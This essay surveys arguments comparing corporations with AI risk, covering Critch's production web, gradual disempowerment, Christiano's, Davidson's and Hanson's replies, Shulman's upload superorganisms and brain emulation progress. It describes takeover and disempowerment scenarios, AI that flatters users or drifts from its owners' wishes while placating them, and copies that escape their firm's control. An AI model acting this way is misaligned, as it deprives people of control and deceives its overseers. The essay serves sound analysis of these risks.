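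Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. A commenter called komponisto wrote that Chiang's subject was capitalism, not AI, and that Chiang was arguing capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. That argument could count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. The comment describes most of the essay well, but not the passage where Chiang explains the fears by the character of the people who have them. Alexander's criticism of that passage is fair.

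Chiang makes a few brief arguments about AI itself. He says that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could as easily describe a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems, and that a clever machine ought to see that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to the second point, since a machine that cares only about strawberries could reflect on its goal and still pursue it. Chiang's own account of corporations is another reply. If a company full of insightful people can act without insight, then intelligence does not guarantee insight in a machine.

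Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes a later essay in which Chiang disputes that AI programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end. If he is right, Arbital's paperclip maximiser and a corporation are alike in one of the main ways they were thought to differ. In 2021 he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". According to NAB Amplify, he remains unconvinced that AI will develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off, but thinks it is dangerous because it increases the power of capitalism, which would give people who fear corporations a reason to fear AI as well.

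The same comparison can also lead to the opposite kind of comfort. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but also great good, and expects life with sentient machines to be much less of a nightmare than most people imagine. So one writer is calm about AI because corporations are the real menace, and another because they have turned out well. Arbital objects to both. Anyone who calls corporations the real danger must first show that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely, and a precedent for something doesn't make it safe. The second mistake is easy to see once the differences are on the table, because people may have coped with corporations precisely because corporations aren't superintelligent. (Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, has a more careful argument from corporations, which doesn't depend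 on their having turned out well.)

Stross makes neither mistake, because he uses the comparison only to forecast how software will behave.

### Uncontrollable without being superintelligent

Defenders of the comparison would do best to drop the word "superintelligence", because people can lose control of an organisation that is no cleverer than they are. To stop a corporation, a government has to notice the harm, agree on a remedy and enforce it against people with lawyers, money and sometimes soldiers. It can fail at any of these steps without anyone outwitting it. Parliament surely had members as clever as the directors of the East India Company, but still took 85 years to remove the Company from power.

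The things corporations do well also make them hard to resist. Devising a lobbying strategy may be like playing Go, but carrying it out is more like building an airliner, because the work can be divided among many people. Several hundred lobbyists can visit several hundred legislators in the same week. Fighting lawsuits and collecting taxes can be divided in the same way.

A defender who takes this line can grant everything Arbital and Miles say about brilliance and self-improvement. Slowness is also less reassuring than it looked, because a corporation only has to be quicker than whoever is trying to stop it, and legislatures are slow too. But the objection about coherence still holds. If a corporation can act only through people who have something to lose, those people can refuse, and its opponents can threaten or persuade them one at a time. The point about paperclips also holds, but only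 for deliberate harm. Employees willing to sell cigarettes would mostly not help with a plan to kill everyone, themselves included, although they might contribute to a catastrophe that nobody intended. Alexander's point holds too, since an uncontrollable corporation is no evidence that AI is safe.

These objections concern organisations with human staff, and only some of them apply to uploads. A thousand uploads of one engineer would escape the limit on speed if their hardware were fast enough, and like Bostrom's copy clan they would probably cooperate better than ordinary colleagues. But Miles's limit applies to them even more strongly, because copies of one person will tend to have the same ideas. If the quality of any two copies' ideas has a correlation of 0.9, the best idea from a million copies will beat her usual standard by about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly the same gain as taking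 the best idea from ten independent people. Speed would partly make up for this by letting the copies make more attempts.

AI-run companies escape most of the objections if the AI is good enough. They have no employees who might go to prison or worry about their families, and they don't have to work at human speed. Miles deliberately excluded companies that use AI from his argument, and one of his own examples shows why his limit wouldn't apply to them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move in one game, the 37th, that a commentator took for a mistake. Miles says a company of human players would never have made that move, because the people in charge would have rejected it even if someone had suggested it. A company that let AlphaGo choose its moves would have played it. But its managers couldn't have told the move from a blunder, and if they had got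 used to approving moves they didn't understand, they would have approved a blunder too.

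## The view that the danger comes when AI replaces the people inside

Much of what restrains a corporation comes from the people in it. Some writers on AI conclude that organisations serve people only while they need people, and that the danger comes when AI can do the work instead. These writers can agree with Arbital and Miles that no corporation is a superintelligence, because what they fear is fairly ordinary companies and governments that no longer need people.

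### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause. "Multipolar" means that several powers compete and no single one is in control. Critch calls the main story the production web.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Competing firms use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle quarrels.
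2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software. Some companies replace their chief executives with it.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a web that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers, with generous pay-offs.
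4. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators who judge companies by whether consumers are better off have no case to bring. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can live.

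Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry. Its exact goal is hidden in a huge number of software settings, which somebody once tuned to produce good business results.

Critch then gives variations on the story. In one, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones must relax theirs or become unimportant. Governments could stop the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The fastest version takes a couple of years. Automated firms win people over with free houses, then cover the Earth with factories that each take six hours to build and produce five more a day. One factory would have about ten million descendants after ten days, even if each shut down after one day.

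### The walk to the restaurant

All the versions end the same way because they contain what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which is a process involving many agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and he catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can walk in front and choose the route at different times, and the group still gets to the restaurant.

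In the production web, the process is competition to produce. Critch describes this competition as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. Whenever a company or country slows down, a faster one takes its business. In another of his examples, military deterrence, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their detection systems report an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies, whether software launches the missiles or officers launch them because they trust the software.

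Critch advises against treating such processes as agents. His account therefore doesn't depend on whether companies have minds or goals of their own, and someone who thinks that only individuals act can accept all of it. Stross's point about revenue doesn't depend on this either, because it holds whoever runs the companies.

The restaurant example also shows why Critch thinks aligning each system separately would not be enough. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave the others. Similarly, shutting down or reforming one company leaves its rivals free to take its place. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against human extinction, but he also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure on those systems. He doesn't claim to know how much pressure would be tolerable.

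One commenter, who has everyone he mentors study Critch's post, is unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to the change. This would delay the production web, perhaps long enough for governments to act.

### Would an aligned company still pay its owners?

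The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more serious objection in the discussion that followed. Suppose a company's software is aligned with its shareholders. It will automate, trade and invest as hard as its rivals do, then spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders want, which surely includes food and oxygen. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why their owners would stop getting any of it. If the owners starve anyway, the software must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense, and ordinary alignment research is the remedy. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made much the same point.

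Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a board starts by holding regular meetings with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so the board tells the software to carry on without them. The software may warn the directors that it will follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may get in the way of one. Critch adds that small losses can multiply, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

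That multiplication assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but Christiano would expect a well-aligned system to help correct them. He also thinks that software is clearly misaligned if it keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. So the two agree that the companies in the story end up misaligned, but they disagree about whether staying aligned would put a company at much of a disadvantage.

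Christiano thinks that spending more on living well puts an investor at only a tiny disadvantage. If investors on average save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, he says, her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of a fortune is proportional to its owner's saving rate, her fortune grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so her share falls by only a little under a third.

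The result depends on people saving nearly everything, though. Christiano gives the present global savings rate as 25%. If people kept to that while machines saved 100%, human fortunes would grow only tenfold while the machines' grew 10,000-fold, and people's share would fall to about a thousandth of what it had been. People would still be ten times as rich, so nobody would need to starve as long as food stayed affordable and the law protected their property, but they would own too little to decide anything important.

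Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let the process go that far. In 2021 he put the economy of the United States at more than $20 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He thought a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown and afford it. Honest AI advisers would tell them that the alternative was their own deaths. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it killed everyone, and about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

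### What the economy, culture and states need people for

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They call a social system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think present economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think the systems' dependence on people matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

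People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, which she earns mainly by working. If AI does the work, her wages stop. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. People might stay comfortable while losing most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford food or land because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

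Culture also needs people to pass ideas on. A belief that killed all its followers would disappear with them, and communities with very harmful customs have tended to lose out to others. This has limited terrible ideologies, though it has never prevented them. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, selected and spread most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, later models learned from them, and models from other companies now slip into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence on the states around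 them.

A state needs taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, which gives it reasons to educate people and let them vote. It would have fewer such reasons if it lived on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil-rich states live on oil. If machines did its policing, it wouldn't have to worry about police refusing an order or joining a coup. AI might also draft laws so complicated that citizens couldn't use them without AI help.

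### How each weakens the others

If one of these systems goes wrong, the others might correct it. Governments regulate markets, for example, and voters influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this influence can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape government policy and public opinion.

Well-meant remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also regulates what they read and watch to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains a good deal of control over what voters know. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the government, but it would also give AI more influence over the state if AI already shaped voters' opinions.

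Similar incentives to adopt AI also act on all three systems at once. Companies want cheaper labour, states want to keep up with their rivals, and many individuals enjoy talking to an AI that never loses patience. None of this requires a power-seeking AI or a human conspiracy.

The basic income example is the best argument in the paper because it shows how people could lose power through a policy that nearly all of them would vote for. But it does not show how fast this would happen or whether voters could reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues describe many pressures and measure few of them, though they propose that statisticians track AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI may fall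 behind countries that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely by 2050. Like his 2021 figures, this is a personal judgment and not the output of a model.

### An AI representative for everyone

If the trouble is that people can't keep up, it might help to give each person an AI representative that can. Kulveit and colleagues include this among their remedies. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks such representatives would help a little but not enough, even if all of them were perfectly loyal.

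He imagines, for illustration, that people now have 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If only people got AI representatives, their share would rise, but nobody has explained why the companies and governments that pay for AI would go without it. So all three get it. If equally capable AI doubled what each could do, the shares would stay the same and people would have lost nothing.

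Kulveit expects organisations to gain more than people do from the same AI. A human brain is already good at running one person, but a company has to spread its thinking over many brains and loses information between them. AI could remove this handicap, which individuals never had. He would bet that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company's AI systems could also share all their information and work towards a single aim, while the AI representatives of a million citizens would have a million different clients and would have to negotiate before they could act together.

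Suppose the same AI doubles what people can do and triples what corporations and states can do. People go from 60 to 120, while corporations and states each go from 20 to 60, so people's share of the total falls to half. If the AI instead multiplies what the organisations can do by six, people, corporations and states each have a third. In both cases people can do twice as much as before but control less of what happens. These multipliers are also invented, but the argument holds as long as the organisations' multiplier is larger.

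Assuming equal AI is also optimistic, because a company can pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers than her own, but they are human, and she or her lawyer might outwit them. Kulveit expects a cheap AI to lose to the most expensive one. He says this isn't certain, because there is no good theory of how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other. His research group tried to study such bargaining by experiment but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

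Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who favours personal representatives, would object to Kulveit's division. He expects people to keep explicit control of organisations, and some of those people to have AI representatives. Companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who don't want to end up dead or powerless. On that view, the corporations' 20% belongs to people, although to few of them. It is a separate share only if corporations are group agents whose goals differ from their owners' goals, so Kulveit's figures work as he intends only if List is right about who acts when a company acts.

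Kulveit's best guess at a solution is something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. He may be right, but relying on such a state is awkward for him because *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states will lose their reasons to serve citizens just when citizens depend on them most.

### Who would be left in charge

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their power this way, but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, Davidson (2025) argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small number of people holding power. He can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

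Davidson's main point is that when wages disappear, humans will still own the machines by default. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies will push those wages down to roughly the cost of the computing power they run on. That leaves them little to save, and governments can tax the rest. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies could lose control without noticing. They could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. Because the process is gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond with the help of AI.

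In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Kulveit answered that shares and taxes are worth something only while a state enforces them, so people would depend on the state even more than they do now. Davidson asked why that would differ from today. One of Kulveit's co-authors gave the good answer that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on investments loses everything. The same co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This reply is weaker because, as another participant noted, such rules keep out AI systems at least as firmly as they do people. The rules would mostly help rich people get richer.

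Kulveit also argued that formal power doesn't guarantee real power. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors date back to about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of control over customs and could spend the revenue, but now he can't. A commenter objected that kings hardly lost their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to others. If so, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one.

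Kulveit's best question was whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. If it served the institution, officials might approve decisions that none of them had really made. Davidson asked why officials would let that happen, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens. Kulveit's answer to the first question was that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. That is sometimes true today, but a president who could simply instruct the AI would be in a stronger position than one who has to work through a bureaucracy.

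Davidson and Shulman both rely on leaders taking good advice. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that they will. He argues that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise, an idea he calls the conservation of wisdom. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Davidson granted that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future much worse than it could have been, but he found it harder to believe that they would fail to warn of everyone's death. Another of Kulveit's co-authors thought that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, staying rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting AI take over afterwards. Selfish leaders could accept that bargain even if the AI were aligned.

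Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the other side's story. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth. The AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power. To keep up, people have to use systems that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99% of the proceeds on the systems' own aims. People gradually adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and anyone who objects sounds like an enemy. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it less likely than AI seeking power or people seizing it, partly because society could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment.

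Davidson's objection works well against the claim that every human being would lose power, but the billions of people who own no AI company and hold no high office have much less reason to be reassured by it. Dependence on people can also still matter, even if misaligned AI or a human power grab is the original cause of a disaster. One participant in the discussion said that fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people were still economically indispensable. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. A government that didn't need its citizens would have one less reason to avoid doing so.

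## The view that uploads could overturn economic and military balances

An upload would put a human mind back into an organisation, but without much of the leverage that workers and soldiers have over their employers. A firm that owned an upload of its best engineer could make another engineer by copying a file. If one copy went on strike, the firm could replace it within minutes.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumes that uploads able to do almost any mental work already exist, and asks how competition would affect them. He concludes that it would favour superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group, and that a country full of them could overpower its rivals. He calls the seven-page paper a very brief sketch.

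### The engineer at ten in the morning

People work much better at some times than at others. Suppose the engineer is at her best at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. A firm that had uploaded her could save her state at regular intervals and keep the version that worked best. For each short job, it would start a copy of that version, let her finish the job, then delete her and free the computer for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer task, such as designing a bridge, one copy might first study the plans, after which the firm would save her again and use copies of that version to design the parts.

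The drawback is that the method creates an enormous number of very short lives. It works best with copies who don't mind their lives being short, because a copy who cared mainly about her own future would try to escape.

Shulman expects even larger gains from experiments. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but the few that helped would add up. If each round took a week and raised output by 2%, output would nearly triple in a year. Some improvements would depend on quirks of this engineer's brain and be useless to anyone else, which would favour a large group of her copies over a mixed staff.

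The same methods could produce loyal workers. The firm could question a saved version of the engineer, put her copies in staged situations where betrayal seemed to benefit them, and inspect the software as it ran. All copies of that version start with the same motives, so tests on some of them are evidence about the others. Their motives would normally drift apart as they had different experiences, but a copy who accepts deletion after an hour has little time to change.

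### Wages at the price of a computer

Suppose an upload of the engineer can earn $60 an hour and the computer she runs on costs $5 an hour. Anyone can make money by running another copy, so people do. The extra copies push wages down, and their demand for computers pushes the cost of computing up, until an hour of her work earns only what it costs to run her. That wage may be far too little for a human to live on.

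From then on, small differences in productivity matter a great deal. If computers cost $10 an hour and ordinary uploads produce $10 of work an hour, a superorganism whose members produce $11 can offer $10.50 for each computer and still make a profit. The ordinary uploads can't match that offer, and unless they have savings they stop running. As with Stross's companies and their revenue, this can happen without anyone wanting it. Superorganisms would also find it easier to protect what they had learned from their experiments. Upload labour would make up so much of a business's costs that businesses would be more tempted to pirate an improved worker than any software today. A superorganism could at least trust its own members, without needing a court, not to make so many copies of themselves that their wages fell.

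A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks a ban might be very expensive because, by the economist Robin Hanson's estimate, upload economies might double in size every few weeks. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One allows superorganisms and its economy doubles every four weeks, while the other restricts them and its economy doubles every five.

| Weeks | Faster economy (start = 1) | Slower economy (start = 1) | Faster divided by slower |
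| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 52 | 8,192 | about 1,350 | about 6 |
| 104 | about 67 million | about 1.8 million | about 37 |

The lead doubles every 20 weeks, so a country that spent a year debating whether to drop its restrictions would end up with about a sixth of its rival's resources. If the same two economies doubled every 20 and every 25 years instead, the faster one would take about 260 years to become six times as large, leaving the slower country plenty of time to change its laws. Shulman expects some countries to drop their restrictions to avoid falling behind so quickly. Others might not get to choose, because a country with a big enough lead could disarm them.

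No economy has ever grown nearly this fast, and the last row of the table shows that none could for long. Uploads could design a power station in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it. If shortages of energy or materials stopped both countries after 20 weeks, the faster-growing one would be only twice as large as the other, a serious but not overwhelming advantage. The argument therefore depends as much on how long the rapid growth lasts as on how fast it is.

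### A war that kills nine in ten

In Shulman's military example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants are individuals who care about their own lives, even victory would be a disaster for them, because each faces a 90% chance of death. A superorganism routinely deletes copies in its daily work, and losing 90% of them in a war would be no worse. It can restore them from saved files once it has built new computers, partly from captured resources. If its population doubled every four weeks, it would recover from the loss in a little over 13 weeks.

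Nuclear deterrence relies on each side fearing retaliation. The example suggests that a superorganism would not fear the usual threat of killing most of the enemy's population.

But Shulman has chosen numbers that suit the point. The attacker has to be sure that its losses will stop at 90%, that the saved files will survive and that it will still have factories able to make computers. If the retaliation destroyed the chip plants, the population might stay at a tenth for years. A rival could also threaten the things a superorganism does care about, its aims and the saved minds that pursue them. A 10% chance of losing every saved file would be a 10% chance of death for the whole group. So deterrence could still work, but a country that wanted to be safe would have to threaten to wipe out the superorganism completely and have weapons able to do it.

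### Police that nobody can bribe

Shulman also thinks that superorganisms could solve problems that people have never solved. A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one trusted person, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before anyone could bribe or convert it. A copy might be watching each of the other residents. The copies could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, limit dangerous experiments on uploads or enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but they could equally well enforce a permanent dictatorship.

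The method could also help with treaties. States that distrust each other have trouble agreeing to inspections, because the access and skills that inspectors need would also let them spy. Shulman imagines two states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that want to limit a dangerous technology.

1. Each side contributes copies to a joint team of inspectors. The team runs inside a program whose code both sides can read, which protects the inspectors from tampering.
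2. All the inspectors examine the same pictures and sensor readings, and each has her own way to warn the world of a violation.
3. Messages from the team have to be short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
4. The inspectors regularly go back to their saved state and forget what they have seen.

If many states joined, the arrangement would amount to a singleton. Shulman thinks uploads would have good reasons to create one. Under fierce competition, a group that refused a risky change to its members' minds could lose to a group that accepted it, even if the change sometimes caused insanity or altered their values. After enough of these changes, the population might lose everything that earlier generations valued. Competition in space could have a similar effect, because colonists who put all their resources into expansion would spread faster than those who stopped to enjoy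 life.

Superorganisms therefore increase the risk of a singleton with terrible values but reduce the risk of endless competition that nobody can stop. Shulman advises choosing, testing and cultivating the first uploads for their benevolence. The success of this approach would depend on the people who do the choosing, and competition might change the uploads' values before they form a singleton.

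### Hanson's reply

Hanson began writing about uploads, which he calls "ems", in 1994. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he doubts that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks.

He starts with a pattern in biology and business, where values agree closely within one animal's brain or one team, but much less within a species, a nation or the world. That is true, but the members of a nation aren't copies of each other. The cells of a human body nearly are, and trillions of them cooperate, many dying when the body no longer needs them. The pattern may therefore depend more on how different the members are than on how many there are. Shulman has this kind of cooperation between near-copies in mind when he compares superorganisms to multicellular life.

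Hanson also rightly distinguishes shared values from coordinated action. A thousand copies of the engineer may all want the bridge to open on time and still order the same steel twice. They would need schedules and managers, as other workers do, but the managers would have less cheating to worry about.

Hanson next argues that a mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of work. Resetting avoids this problem because it restores the whole mind, values included, but it also destroys everything the copy has learned. This leads to his best argument, which is that if one central mind only ever sends out brief copies, no copy becomes a specialist. An engineer who has spent two years on bridges can't merge memories with one who has spent two years on tunnels, and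 a version who is fairly good at both will be worse at each than the specialists.

A superorganism would have to choose between resetting its members and letting them learn. Shulman's repeated snapshots help a little, since the firm can save the bridge specialist and copy her. But her loyalties may have changed over two years, so the firm has to repeat its loyalty tests. The choice is hardest in the most powerful jobs, because a general or a chief scientist has to remember earlier work, while a guard may be able to work in hourly shifts with no memory of the last one.

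Hanson suspects that making minds more loyal would reduce some other quality, such as mental agility, because evolution has already adapted people to working in loyal teams. This is the weakest of his objections, because a superorganism wouldn't have to redesign anyone if it could find one person, among billions, who was both brilliant and unusually devoted.

His main alternative is contracts. Farmers have always faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough, and they managed with property and trade. A copy could even agree to the terms of her life before it began, including that it would end when she could no longer pay for her computer. The economy would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving her, and applying them among copies of one person would take little extra effort. This is a good answer for business. A firm could hire the ten-in-the-morning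 engineer for one hour at a time, and it wouldn't need her devotion if a court would enforce the contract. But Shulman thinks shared values are most useful where no court can help, such as between hostile states or within the police who enforce the court's decisions. It's also unlikely that many uploads would sign a contract to fight in a war with a 90% chance of death.

Finally, Hanson says that even if the benefits of shared values outweighed the drawbacks, organisations would only become somewhat larger than they are now, and he sees nothing in the argument that would make them grow to cover the world. That is a fair criticism of the idea that market competition alone would produce a singleton. A singleton could still come about through treaties or conquest, which don't require everyone to share values.

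Hanson's reply also does not remove the economic danger. Uploads who worked under ordinary contracts and did not want to join a superorganism would still drive wages down to the cost of hardware, and Hanson himself estimates that their economies might double every few weeks. A country that kept uploads out would fall behind whether or not they formed superorganisms.

### Would the copies accept deletion?

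Shulman gives several reasons why uploads might accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same person. On such a view, deleting a copy who has lived for one hour, while another carries on from the saved state, is no worse than forgetting a wild night. Other uploads might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer the view that she dies.

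This is weak support. The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the moment she pressed the button, but nobody will remember the deleted engineer's last hour. Shulman admits that the survey didn't ask about copies who exist side by side. The engineer's loss also grows with time, from an hour's work to perhaps two years of friendships. And people don't always act on their theories about death, since even someone who sincerely believes in heaven will run out of a burning building.

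On the other hand, a superorganism needs only one suitable person to agree, because every member starts as a copy of her. It is harder to know that her copies will still agree when the time comes. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 test copies to the end of their hour and none resists. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would resist in similar circumstances. In a workforce of a billion, that could still mean about three million rebels. A million tests would lower the limit to about 3,000, provided that the copies couldn't tell a test from the real thing. Even one rebel could be a serious problem if she reached a computer outside the firm's control, because she could copy herself too.

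The owner of the hardware could also delete copies who objected, if the law gave uploads no right to refuse. But then its workers would be captives, and it couldn't trust them with an army.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has yet made a faithful upload of any animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. Shulman's argument requires something close to an emulation, because an employer can't reliably predict a copy's loyalty in a new situation from a good imitation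 of the original person's past.

An emulation needs recordings of a living brain as well as a map of its connections (a connectome). To make a detailed map, researchers have to cut the dead brain into very thin slices or swell it with a gel, then photograph it under a microscope and trace each neuron. Most of the figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of connections | What models reproduce |
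| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete | zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | control of eye movements, swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | responses of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | activity in small parts of the cortex |
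| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | activity of brain-sized networks with approximate wiring |

The fly is the most impressive case. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues simulated every neuron in the fly's brain with the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, fires when they reach a threshold, then starts again. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses (the points where two neurons meet) and multiplying by a single number for the whole brain. They tuned that number until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons strongly activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model's predictions were then correct in 91% of 164 experimental comparisons. A good deal of a fly's behaviour seems to depend on its wiring. But the model couldn't learn, and its neurons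 were silent until something stimulated them.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon had connected Shiu's model to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, but it can't form long-term memories. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts were measured in a real brain, and the rest was predicted or assumed. The map also lacked the motor neurons in the fly's body, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, so Eon linked signals from the brain to movement patterns already in the virtual body.

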